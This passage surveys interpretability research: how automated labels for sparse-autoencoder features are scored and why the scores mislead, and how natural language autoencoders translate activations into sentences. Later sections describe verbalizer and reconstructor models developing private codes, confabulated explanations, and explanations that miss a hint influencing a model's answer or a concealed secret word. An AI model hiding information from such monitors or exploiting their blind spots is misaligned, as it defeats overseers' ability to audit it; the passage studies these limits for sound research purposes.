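2. Show a language model 40 excerpts that activate the feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Ask it for a short description.
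3. Give the description to a language model that acts as a judge, and see how well it can predict the feature's activity on other excerpts.

One feature is active on phrases like "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label describes words for movement or change, often with a return or reversal, where a person might have written "going back".

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

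Bills and colleagues used *simulation*. The judge reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ are averages over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1, and so do predictions that are always twice the true value, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

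*Detection* is simpler than simulation and costs much less. The judge sees whole excerpts and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge checks whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A label that gives the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

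To see how different mistakes affect a detection score, suppose a feature is active on passages about appeals against a court's ruling. The judge is given 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. We can score its answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating excerpts it accepts and the share of non-activating excerpts it rejects. Guessing scores 0.50. The table compares three possible labels, first when the non-activating excerpts are chosen at random and then when they are legal texts that don't mention an appeal.

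| Label | Activating excerpts accepted | Random excerpts accepted | Score | Other legal texts accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 100 | 2 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Appeals in murder cases | 60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Appeals against a ruling | 95 | 0 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.95 |

With random excerpts, "law" scores best of the three labels because few random texts are about the law. It is still a poor description of the feature. If the feature is active on one excerpt in 10,000 and 2% of all excerpts are about the law, only one legal excerpt in 200 activates it. The narrow label is right whenever it applies but misses 40% of the excerpts that activate the feature. Testing on random excerpts penalizes narrow labels but barely lowers the scores of broad ones, so a score means little unless we know how the researchers chose the excerpts that don't activate the feature.

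### Labels drawn from the strongest activations

Narrow labels often come from showing the labelling model only the excerpts that activate a feature most. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling excerpts from the whole range of activation. They scored the labels for more than 500 features, using 100 excerpts that activate each feature (ten from each tenth of the range) and 100 that don't. Labels based on the strongest excerpts more reliably excluded text that doesn't activate the feature, but they also excluded more of the text that activates it weakly, and their average scores were lower.

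But sampling from the whole range sometimes made the labels too vague to be useful. The cause might be the labelling model, or it could be the feature itself. The label "Arabic script", for example, fits the Arabic feature well only where the feature is strongly active, and no short label could be accurate over its whole range. If researchers take both the examples and the test excerpts from the strong end, as many have done, the label looks accurate and they don't find out whether it fits weaker activations.

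### How much a score depends on the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change something that shouldn't matter. They took about 250 features at a time from SAEs on two language models, and varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the label, and the label's wording. Their measure of reliability is

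$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score from one condition to the next. They count anything below 0.5 as poor.

Rewording the label hardly affected detection scores, with a reliability of 0.82 for one model and 0.93 for the other. Drawing different examples from the same texts lowered reliability to 0.18 and 0.07. For simulation scores, it was about zero. The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. Fuzzing scores, which agreed best with people in the earlier study, were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

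Averages over many features were much steadier. On the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, one of them computer code. But the design of the SAE never accounted for more than about 11% of the variance in scores, less than the choices in the pipeline did, so a small difference between two published averages may have nothing to do with the SAEs. The score for a single label is less reliable still, because it may largely reflect which examples the pipeline happened to draw.

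### Test items that give away the answer

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked at fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features and their labels. In excerpts that activate a feature, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's peak activation. In the other excerpts, it marks random tokens, choosing how many by counting all the active tokens in the activating excerpts, including weak ones. The other excerpts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

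Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks, ignoring both the label and the text, and answers "yes" unless the count equals the number used in the wrong excerpts. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the labels. The rule requires the number of marks in the wrong excerpts as an input. A version that infers this number from the unlabelled test items scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

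Simulation tests have a similar weakness, because they usually mix texts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had labelled, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Predicting each text's true average activation for every token in it would have scored 0.288, even though this doesn't distinguish between tokens within a text. Much of a label's score can therefore come from describing the general topic of the strongest texts.

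This does not prove that the language models used these clues. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The published gap between two SAEs also remained. So the rankings may well be right, although the scores are hard to interpret. Chen proposes as a standard that a judge with the real label should beat every rule that ignores the label, and that a judge with another feature's label should not. One commercial model nearly met this standard on newly cut texts, with a correlation of 0.331 for real labels and 0.013 for shuffled ones.

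### Good labels for an untrained model

Even an accurate score may not show that the model learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They trained the SAEs normally, whereas Korznikov and colleagues had randomised parts of the SAE. In a further control, they replaced each token with fresh random noise, so the model received a different input each time the same word appeared.

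The researchers labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The control scored close to chance. The random models scored much closer to the trained ones than the control did, and for the largest model the random and trained results overlapped. The gap between random and trained was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

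A random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can easily find a feature for one word. In a random copy of the largest model, one feature's strongest examples were all "small" and another's were all "tasks". Labels for such features can be accurate, but they describe the input text rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in the random ones, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which makes them better candidates for learned concepts.

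The examples also show how vague a label can be. The three strongest examples for one feature of a random model had only the spelling "Stark" in common, as in Tony Stark and the Starkville orchestra. The language model still labelled the feature as nouns for individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

### Several labels for one feature, and names for clusters

If a feature responds to several unrelated things, a single label has to leave some out or become very vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method, PRISM, that can give a feature several labels. It collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, and a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. K-means sorts the texts into five clusters, and a language model labels each cluster based on the 20 texts in it that activate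 the feature most. OpenAI's researchers had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an".

To test a label, PRISM has a language model write texts that fit it, and measures how often these activate the neuron more than ordinary texts do. Chance is 0.50. The best of a neuron's five labels scored 0.85 on average. When the researchers put random sentences into the clusters, the language model still supplied labels, and the best of the five scored 0.68. The best of five noisy scores will usually beat chance even when the clusters are meaningless, so the average over all five labels is a fairer measure. That average was 0.65 for the real clusters and 0.54 for the random ones.

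Because PRISM always makes five clusters, a feature with one clear meaning gets five similar labels, and the method treats their similarity as a sign that the feature has one meaning. A list of labels can also omit what the members of a cross-cutting category share. PRISM might describe "animals in the air" as birds, bats and butterflies, each of which is a familiar concept, and leave out that they are all flying. The feature for words that come before a mathematical noun phrase would be even harder to describe this way, since a list of "the", "this" and "special" doesn't show what they have in common.

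Researchers name clusters of whole documents in much the same way, by asking a language model what the members of each cluster share. The name depends on which members they include in the prompt. Suppose the 20 documents nearest the centre of a cluster of news stories are all about criminal trials, while those near the edge are about policing and prison budgets. The name "Criminal trials" would fit the central documents but not the cluster as a whole. A detection test would reveal this if it included documents from the edge, along with documents from the neighbouring cluster as near misses, but a test that used only central documents and random ones probably wouldn't.

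### Labels based on what a feature does

All these labels describe the inputs that activate a feature, but its effect on the output can be quite different, as with the "primary" and "hair" features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes two ways to write a label from the effect. The first uses a single matrix multiplication to project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary, then lists the 50 words it most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses. The second fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a label.

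To test the labels, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote some text, then did the same with two random features. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels written from activating inputs, compared with 57% and 55% with labels from the two output-based methods. Input-based labels did better at predicting which sentences activate a feature. That test was fairly easy, though, because a label passed if five sentences written to fit it activated the feature more on average than five neutral ones. "Law" could pass for the appeals feature if just one of its five sentences mentioned an appeal.

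Some features make sense only when we look at both the text that activates them and the words they promote. One feature is active on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together these suggest expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". Paulo and colleagues found another feature that makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. A low score for an input-based label is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no human meaning.

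Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights instead of example texts. They list the ten words that a feature most promotes and check whether these are spelled alike, whether the model represents them as similar, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few words. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests. That share depends on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer. But the features that pass do affect the words they promote. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off a feature that passed changed the score of its top word more than switching off a comparable feature that failed, in tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

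The features that fail may still be useful. Some may act through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words as it reads. Such a feature could change which earlier words the model draws on without directly promoting any word. Someone who had traced the computation might find the feature's function easy to describe, but neither a list of the texts that activate it nor a list of the words it promotes would be likely to reveal that function.

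### Searching for counterexamples

Another way to improve a label is to try to prove it wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does this for features that seem to detect reasoning. A language model writes texts that contain the pattern the feature is supposed to respond to but no reasoning. It also paraphrases reasoning texts that activate the feature, changing their vocabulary and style. The researchers then run both sets of texts through the model the feature came from. If the texts without reasoning activate the feature and the paraphrases don't, the feature probably responds to certain words or phrases, and the language model revises its description.

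For the appeals feature, a language model might write one text about an appeal for charity and another, without the word "appeal", about a losing party who asks a higher court to reconsider. If only the charity text activates the feature, the label should be "the word 'appeal'". This could easily go unnoticed in ordinary test excerpts, because the word and the idea nearly always occur together in legal text.

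A label can pass such tests and still fail to single out its feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a check for labels that fit unrelated features equally well, and they count distinguishing a feature from similar ones as part of strong evidence. In a dictionary with 131,000 features, dozens might fit "legal terms", and someone who searched for that label would not know which of them to watch.

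### How filtering hides mismatch

Researchers also use scores to choose which categories to show people. Suppose an algorithm finds 1,000 categories, of which 600 closely match human concepts and 400 don't. A filter based on scores keeps 90% of the good matches and 30% of the others, leaving 540 and 120. About 82% of the remaining categories match human concepts, compared with 60% of the original set. The filter works as intended, but people who see only the remaining categories will overestimate how often the algorithm's categories match human concepts.

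Some features can't be labeled from their inputs because they are rarely or never active in the sample text. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features were never active in their 10 million tokens, and that 30% were active no more than 200 times. Many of these were probably active on kinds of text that the sample lacked, since only 1% of features were never active when the researchers used text closer to the model's training data. Excerpts of 32 tokens also make it hard to label a feature that depends on a whole page.

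Other filters select features with a clear meaning. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to rate features from 1 to 5. A feature gets the top score for consistency if nearly all the marked words share one clear property, and its label may list several things only if they are all examples of a single property. This is a sensible way to choose good examples of features, but a cross-cutting category whose common property has no name would probably get a low score, even if the model being studied used it constantly.

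Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also filter for usefulness. They train an SAE on an image model, have a language model describe the images that activate each feature most, and turn the descriptions into candidate concepts. A language model then scores the candidates, and the researchers discard the low scorers. A concept scores high if it is visible, helps tell the classes apart, and is not a shortcut such as a description of the background. This filter makes sense for building a classifier that people can check, but treating the result as a list of what the original model had learned would be a serious mistake, because image models do use backgrounds and the filter removes those concepts.

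The final classifier uses only the named concepts and is almost as accurate as one that uses the image model's full output, averaging 87.0% compared with 87.4% over 11 tasks. This accuracy is only weak evidence that the names are right, because of how the method chooses them. It represents each concept by the direction that the image model gives to its name, and it picks names whose directions together reproduce the images' representations as closely as possible. A large enough set of different directions can do that whatever the names mean.

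A pipeline can also restrict names to a fixed list. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP in which most of the 55,296 features are inactive for any one image or text. To name each feature, they searched a list of 98,619 words for those that activate it most. The words and the images agreed well for most features. The features form freely during training, so the list limits only their names. But some word always ranks first, even if it fits the feature badly. One feature responds to British money, buildings and food, and the words that activate it most are mainly city names. The researchers call it "British", but a program that took the top word would probably have named it after a city.

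## Translating a model's internal state into sentences

Each label describes only one feature, so even a list of accurate labels can leave out how the features fit together. Suppose a model reads about a yellow shovel and a blue bucket. The active features might be labelled "yellow", "blue", "shovel" and "bucket", and the same features could easily be active for a blue shovel and a yellow bucket. A sentence can make clear which object is which colour.

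Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary English. They point out that SAEs, besides being limited to a fixed vocabulary, miss some concepts unpredictably and learn features that someone must interpret after training. Their method encodes an activation as English text, from which a second model rebuilds the activation, so it needs no separate labelling step.

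### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. It handles an activation $h$ as follows:

1. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers insert $h$, suitably rescaled, where the numbers for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go.
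2. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$, which consists of a few short passages and is under 500 tokens long.
3. The *reconstructor* reads $z$ but never sees $h$. It has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a final linear step turns its activation on the last token into a guess at $h$.

Training tries to make the average squared error of that guess small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2$$

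Here $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, because the words it chooses don't change smoothly with its weights. It writes explanations, and training makes those that lead to good reconstructions more likely.

The loss doesn't require $z$ to be true, or even to be in English. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of a word, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the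 reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. During later training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from this style of writing.

After the warm start, the NLAs explained about 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8. The explanations also became more informative about facts the researchers could check, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

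To test whether the two models were encoding information in the order of the passages or the choice of synonyms, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor uses doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

An explanation in words is easy to edit, so researchers can directly test whether it is connected to the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits repeatedly, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

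The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference,

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z_{\text{original}}),$$

to the model's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, with endings such as "like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced muddled lines, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

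This could have worked just because $\Delta$ makes the word "mouse" more likely. Another edit avoids that problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. The edit didn't ask for an odd number, so it must have affected something earlier than the choice of answer. The set-up was fragile, though, and the behaviour did not seem to recur on the public version of the model.

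Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these edits affect the output but doubt that they reveal a belief. The difference between the original and edited explanations contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to a prompt that penalized even numbers. Both experiments also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a useful change in activation, but not that the rest of the verbalizer's original explanation was correct.

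### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text, an error researchers call confabulation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, gives an example from the rabbit couplet, where the explanation quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. Blank and colleagues found that nearly every NLA explanation they examined contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, according to Denamganaï's summary in a paper discussed below.

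Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the explanations into claims and check each against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the passage's subject.

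They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims did more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were too noisy to use for identifying individual false claims. The trends fit the way the loss works, because a false claim that is close to the truth can still help the reconstruction. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle probably still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

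Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic reads explanations for recurring themes and tries to confirm anything important by another method. This is sensible, but the evidence that recurring claims are more reliable comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether recurrence is as good a guide to claims about the model's reasoning. If the verbalizer tends to attribute certain motives to the model, it may repeat the same mistake at every token.

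### Why reconstruction can't fix what the words mean

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the explanations correctly. For example, suppose an NLA handles only two activations, one from a conversation about trademarks and one from a conversation about copyright, and describes each in one word. If the verbalizer swaps the two words and the reconstructor swaps them back, the reconstruction score stays the same, but a reader would mistake each conversation for the other.

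| Version | Source of the activation | Verbalizer writes | Reconstructor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trademark conversation | "trademark" | Trademark activation |
| Ordinary | Copyright conversation | "copyright" | Copyright activation |
| Swapped | Trademark conversation | "copyright" | Trademark activation |
| Swapped | Copyright conversation | "trademark" | Copyright activation |

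Both versions return the right activation every time, so they get the same score, even though a person reading the swapped version would be wrong about every conversation.

The general proof is just as short. Let $s$ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, and let $s^{-1}$ be the rule that undoes it. The new verbalizer writes $s(V(h))$, and the new reconstructor applies $s^{-1}$ before reading. The result is

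$$R\big(s^{-1}(s(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h)),$$

which is what the original pair would have returned. Any score that depends only on the round trip is therefore unchanged. How well a reader does, on the other hand, depends on whether the reader and the verbalizer give the words the same meanings. The difficulty is close to Quine's about "gavagai", except that here the two models can agree perfectly with each other and still mislead everyone else.

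The proof shows that the ordinary meanings of an NLA's words have to come from the warm start and the penalty, because the score can't supply them. It doesn't show that real NLAs swap their words. The warm start teaches them ordinary English, and nothing in later training particularly favors exchanging "trademark" and "copyright".

Zhang and Turner show in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (2026) how much an NLA's explanations depend on the warm start. They started one NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B on entirely implausible summaries. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the standard version. Only 7.6% of the standard version's claims counted as plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, so even a sensible start doesn't fully protect the explanations.

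Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) found something closer to the swap in small artificial tests. The texts came from templates, so a program could determine exactly what was true. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied far less on the false wording but still relied on the true claims.

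There is also good evidence that verbalizers respond to activations in a way that fits the ordinary meanings of words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic on activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer. When the activations came from the words themselves, the expected word, here "queen", appeared in 80–87% of explanations. The subtracted word almost never appeared. No text had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer couldn't simply have been summarising one. The arithmetic worked much less well with activations from most of the later tokens they tested.

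An explanation can identify an activation without explaining it, even if every word keeps its usual meaning. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, replacing the part about softening bad news with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score little or not at all.

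### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï tested how much this matters to readers of the explanations, using published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B (96 conversations) and Google's Gemma 3 12B (93 conversations). A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model read the NLA's explanation and picked the account that the explanation supported.

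The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.50. A judge can sometimes beat that without useful evidence, because all the rivals are edits of the same sentence and the original may stand out. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with an explanation taken from a different conversation. This gives a floor, and the result is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right explanation closes:

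$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation instead of an explanation, the gain was 92–100%.

The same explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account described. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, most methods that read Qwen's explanations or activations gained 58–74%. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. So an explanation usually contains enough information to identify its conversation, but often not enough to tell whether the conversation was about trademarks or copyright.

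A private code doesn't seem to be the main cause. Gemma's reconstructor could use Qwen's explanations to separate true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor. Gemma's explanations showed some sign of a private code, since Gemma's own reconstructor did better with them than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording. But both NLAs had trouble telling true accounts from similar false ones.

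The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair to NLAs. Denamganaï kept a rival only if a model that read the transcript had rejected it, which almost guarantees the transcript a high score. Each explanation also came from a single activation, two tokens from the end of the conversation, which may no longer have contained the details. A probe trained to recover the general content of the conversation from the activation gained only 17%, or 5% after a paraphrase of the true account. Part of the failure may therefore come from information missing from the activation rather than from how the verbalizer describes it. Anthropic's practice of reading many tokens would probably do better.

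Dingeto's audit of a published Qwen NLA had similar results. Of 1,517 specific claims changed one at a time, only about 2% clearly affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses information known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their main content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score depends mostly on the general subject.

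### Finding what the transcript doesn't show

An NLA is useful for revealing things that aren't in the text, but many tests don't check for that. Reading a conversation is enough to tell whether it is about trademarks, for example. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that earlier methods of this kind could pass popular tests without any access to the activations. A verbalizer can also answer from its own knowledge, even if the model under study lacks that knowledge.

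Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that a model picks up but can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked for the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the dates when old books were written, and the ages of bloggers. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better when it read NLA explanations of its activations than when it read the original texts. This is probably the best evidence that NLAs can add information to a transcript, but the verbalizer may have learned to make inferences that Qwen itself never made. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the explanations would add less for someone who could ask Opus.

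It is harder to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose Qwen answers B to a multiple-choice question. If it switches to D when the prompt adds that a professor favours D, the hint changed the answer. If the prompt instead says the professor favours B and Qwen still answers B, the hint didn't change it. In both transcripts Qwen gives the answer the hint recommended, so we can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the run without a hint.

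Denamganaï asked judges to distinguish these cases from the NLA's explanation of the activation just before the answer. A judge could do well by always blaming the hint when it pointed to a wrong option, so some of the tests used only wrong hints. No method that used the explanations gained more than 8%, and none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. Yet a probe trained on the activations could tell the cases apart fairly well, scoring 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma, where guessing would score 0.50, so the activations contained information missing from the explanations.

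Bazzani and Mossing ran a different hint test, on which NLAs improved early in training and then stopped improving. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results count against this as a general explanation, although the models and tasks were different. Sood concludes in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that NLAs can put an influence into words without revealing whether it changed the outcome.

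### Attempts to repair the method

More training doesn't reliably improve the explanations. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the explanations became less useful for dating old books and for identifying the methods Qwen might have used for mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer may have been replacing facts useful to people with ones more useful to the reconstructor.

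The verbalizer can raise the reconstructor's score by quoting the original text without explaining anything. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its longest exact quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text accounted for 0.64 of the variance. A score in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported is therefore possible without any description of the model's state.

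Their improved NLA reads activations from 28 layers, plus a weighted summary of earlier positions, but still has to reconstruct only one layer. This helped it find information that is clearer in early layers, such as a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. Near the end of training, they had a language model reward true claims and penalize false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to most other scores. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague descriptions instead. One description of a Korean-language event had named many wrong universities, and it became "academic event or presentation". The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so it may not improve claims about the model's reasoning.

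Dingeto's repair changes the model under study by training it so that simple classifiers can still read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial tests, new NLAs then described those facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real model, the verbalizer was right about the chosen facts only 44–46% of the time, compared with almost never without the repair. A separate probe could check the verbalizer's claims much more reliably. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, which removes much of the reason for using an unsupervised method.

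### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An *activation oracle* is also a language model with an activation in its prompt, but it answers questions about the activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It is trained on questions with known answers instead of on reconstruction, so its training directly rewards correct answers. Researchers usually have no such answers for questions about hidden motives, so the oracle has to generalise to these from the questions it was trained on.

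An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" may be plausible whatever the activation contains. An NLA description that mentions Russian without a question about it is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points, and that some answers stated made-up details confidently. In Denamganaï's test on Gemma, an oracle's descriptions gave the judge a gain of 19%, slightly below the NLA's. That test used the general request "Describe this text", so it doesn't show how well oracles answer the specific questions they are meant for.

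The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, doesn't write text at all. It ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation tends to push the model towards producing them, now or later. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the formula:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

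The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over many texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the final layer. The function $N$ rescales the result, $W_U$ gives each word in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats the activation as if it were already in the final layer.

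The J-lens applies the same calculation to every activation, so its output can't contain an invented quotation or motive. But it can only rank single tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B reads a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, it should represent the concept of a black hole before it answers "event horizon". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that word alone doesn't show that the concept is a black hole.

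Gong, Huang and Wang therefore use the top-ranked tokens to suggest longer phrases, and score each phrase by how well its representation matches the activation. With the J-lens, the right phrase reached the top ten for 37% of 2,400 prompts, averaged over five models. When they supplied the right phrase as a candidate, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time. The main difficulty is generating the right phrase. A verbalizer can generate phrases easily, but they are not always accurate.

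### What a sentence adds to a label, and what it hides

A sentence such as "The user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English" is a much more useful clue than two active features labelled "Russian" and "English". A clue of this kind helped Anthropic's researchers trace a fault in the training data during their audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The verbalizer can also describe a combination that no one has thought to look for, and an auditor can read its description without examining hundreds of examples.

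A feature exists independently of its label, so anyone who doubts the label "starts with S" can run the feature on every word in a dictionary and discover that it doesn't activate on "short". A sentence from an NLA, by contrast, doesn't correspond to a fixed set of cases. The NLA produces a new sentence for each activation and may describe the same thing in different words, so there is no category whose precision and recall we could measure. We can check the claims one by one, but only when we have another way to find out whether they are true.

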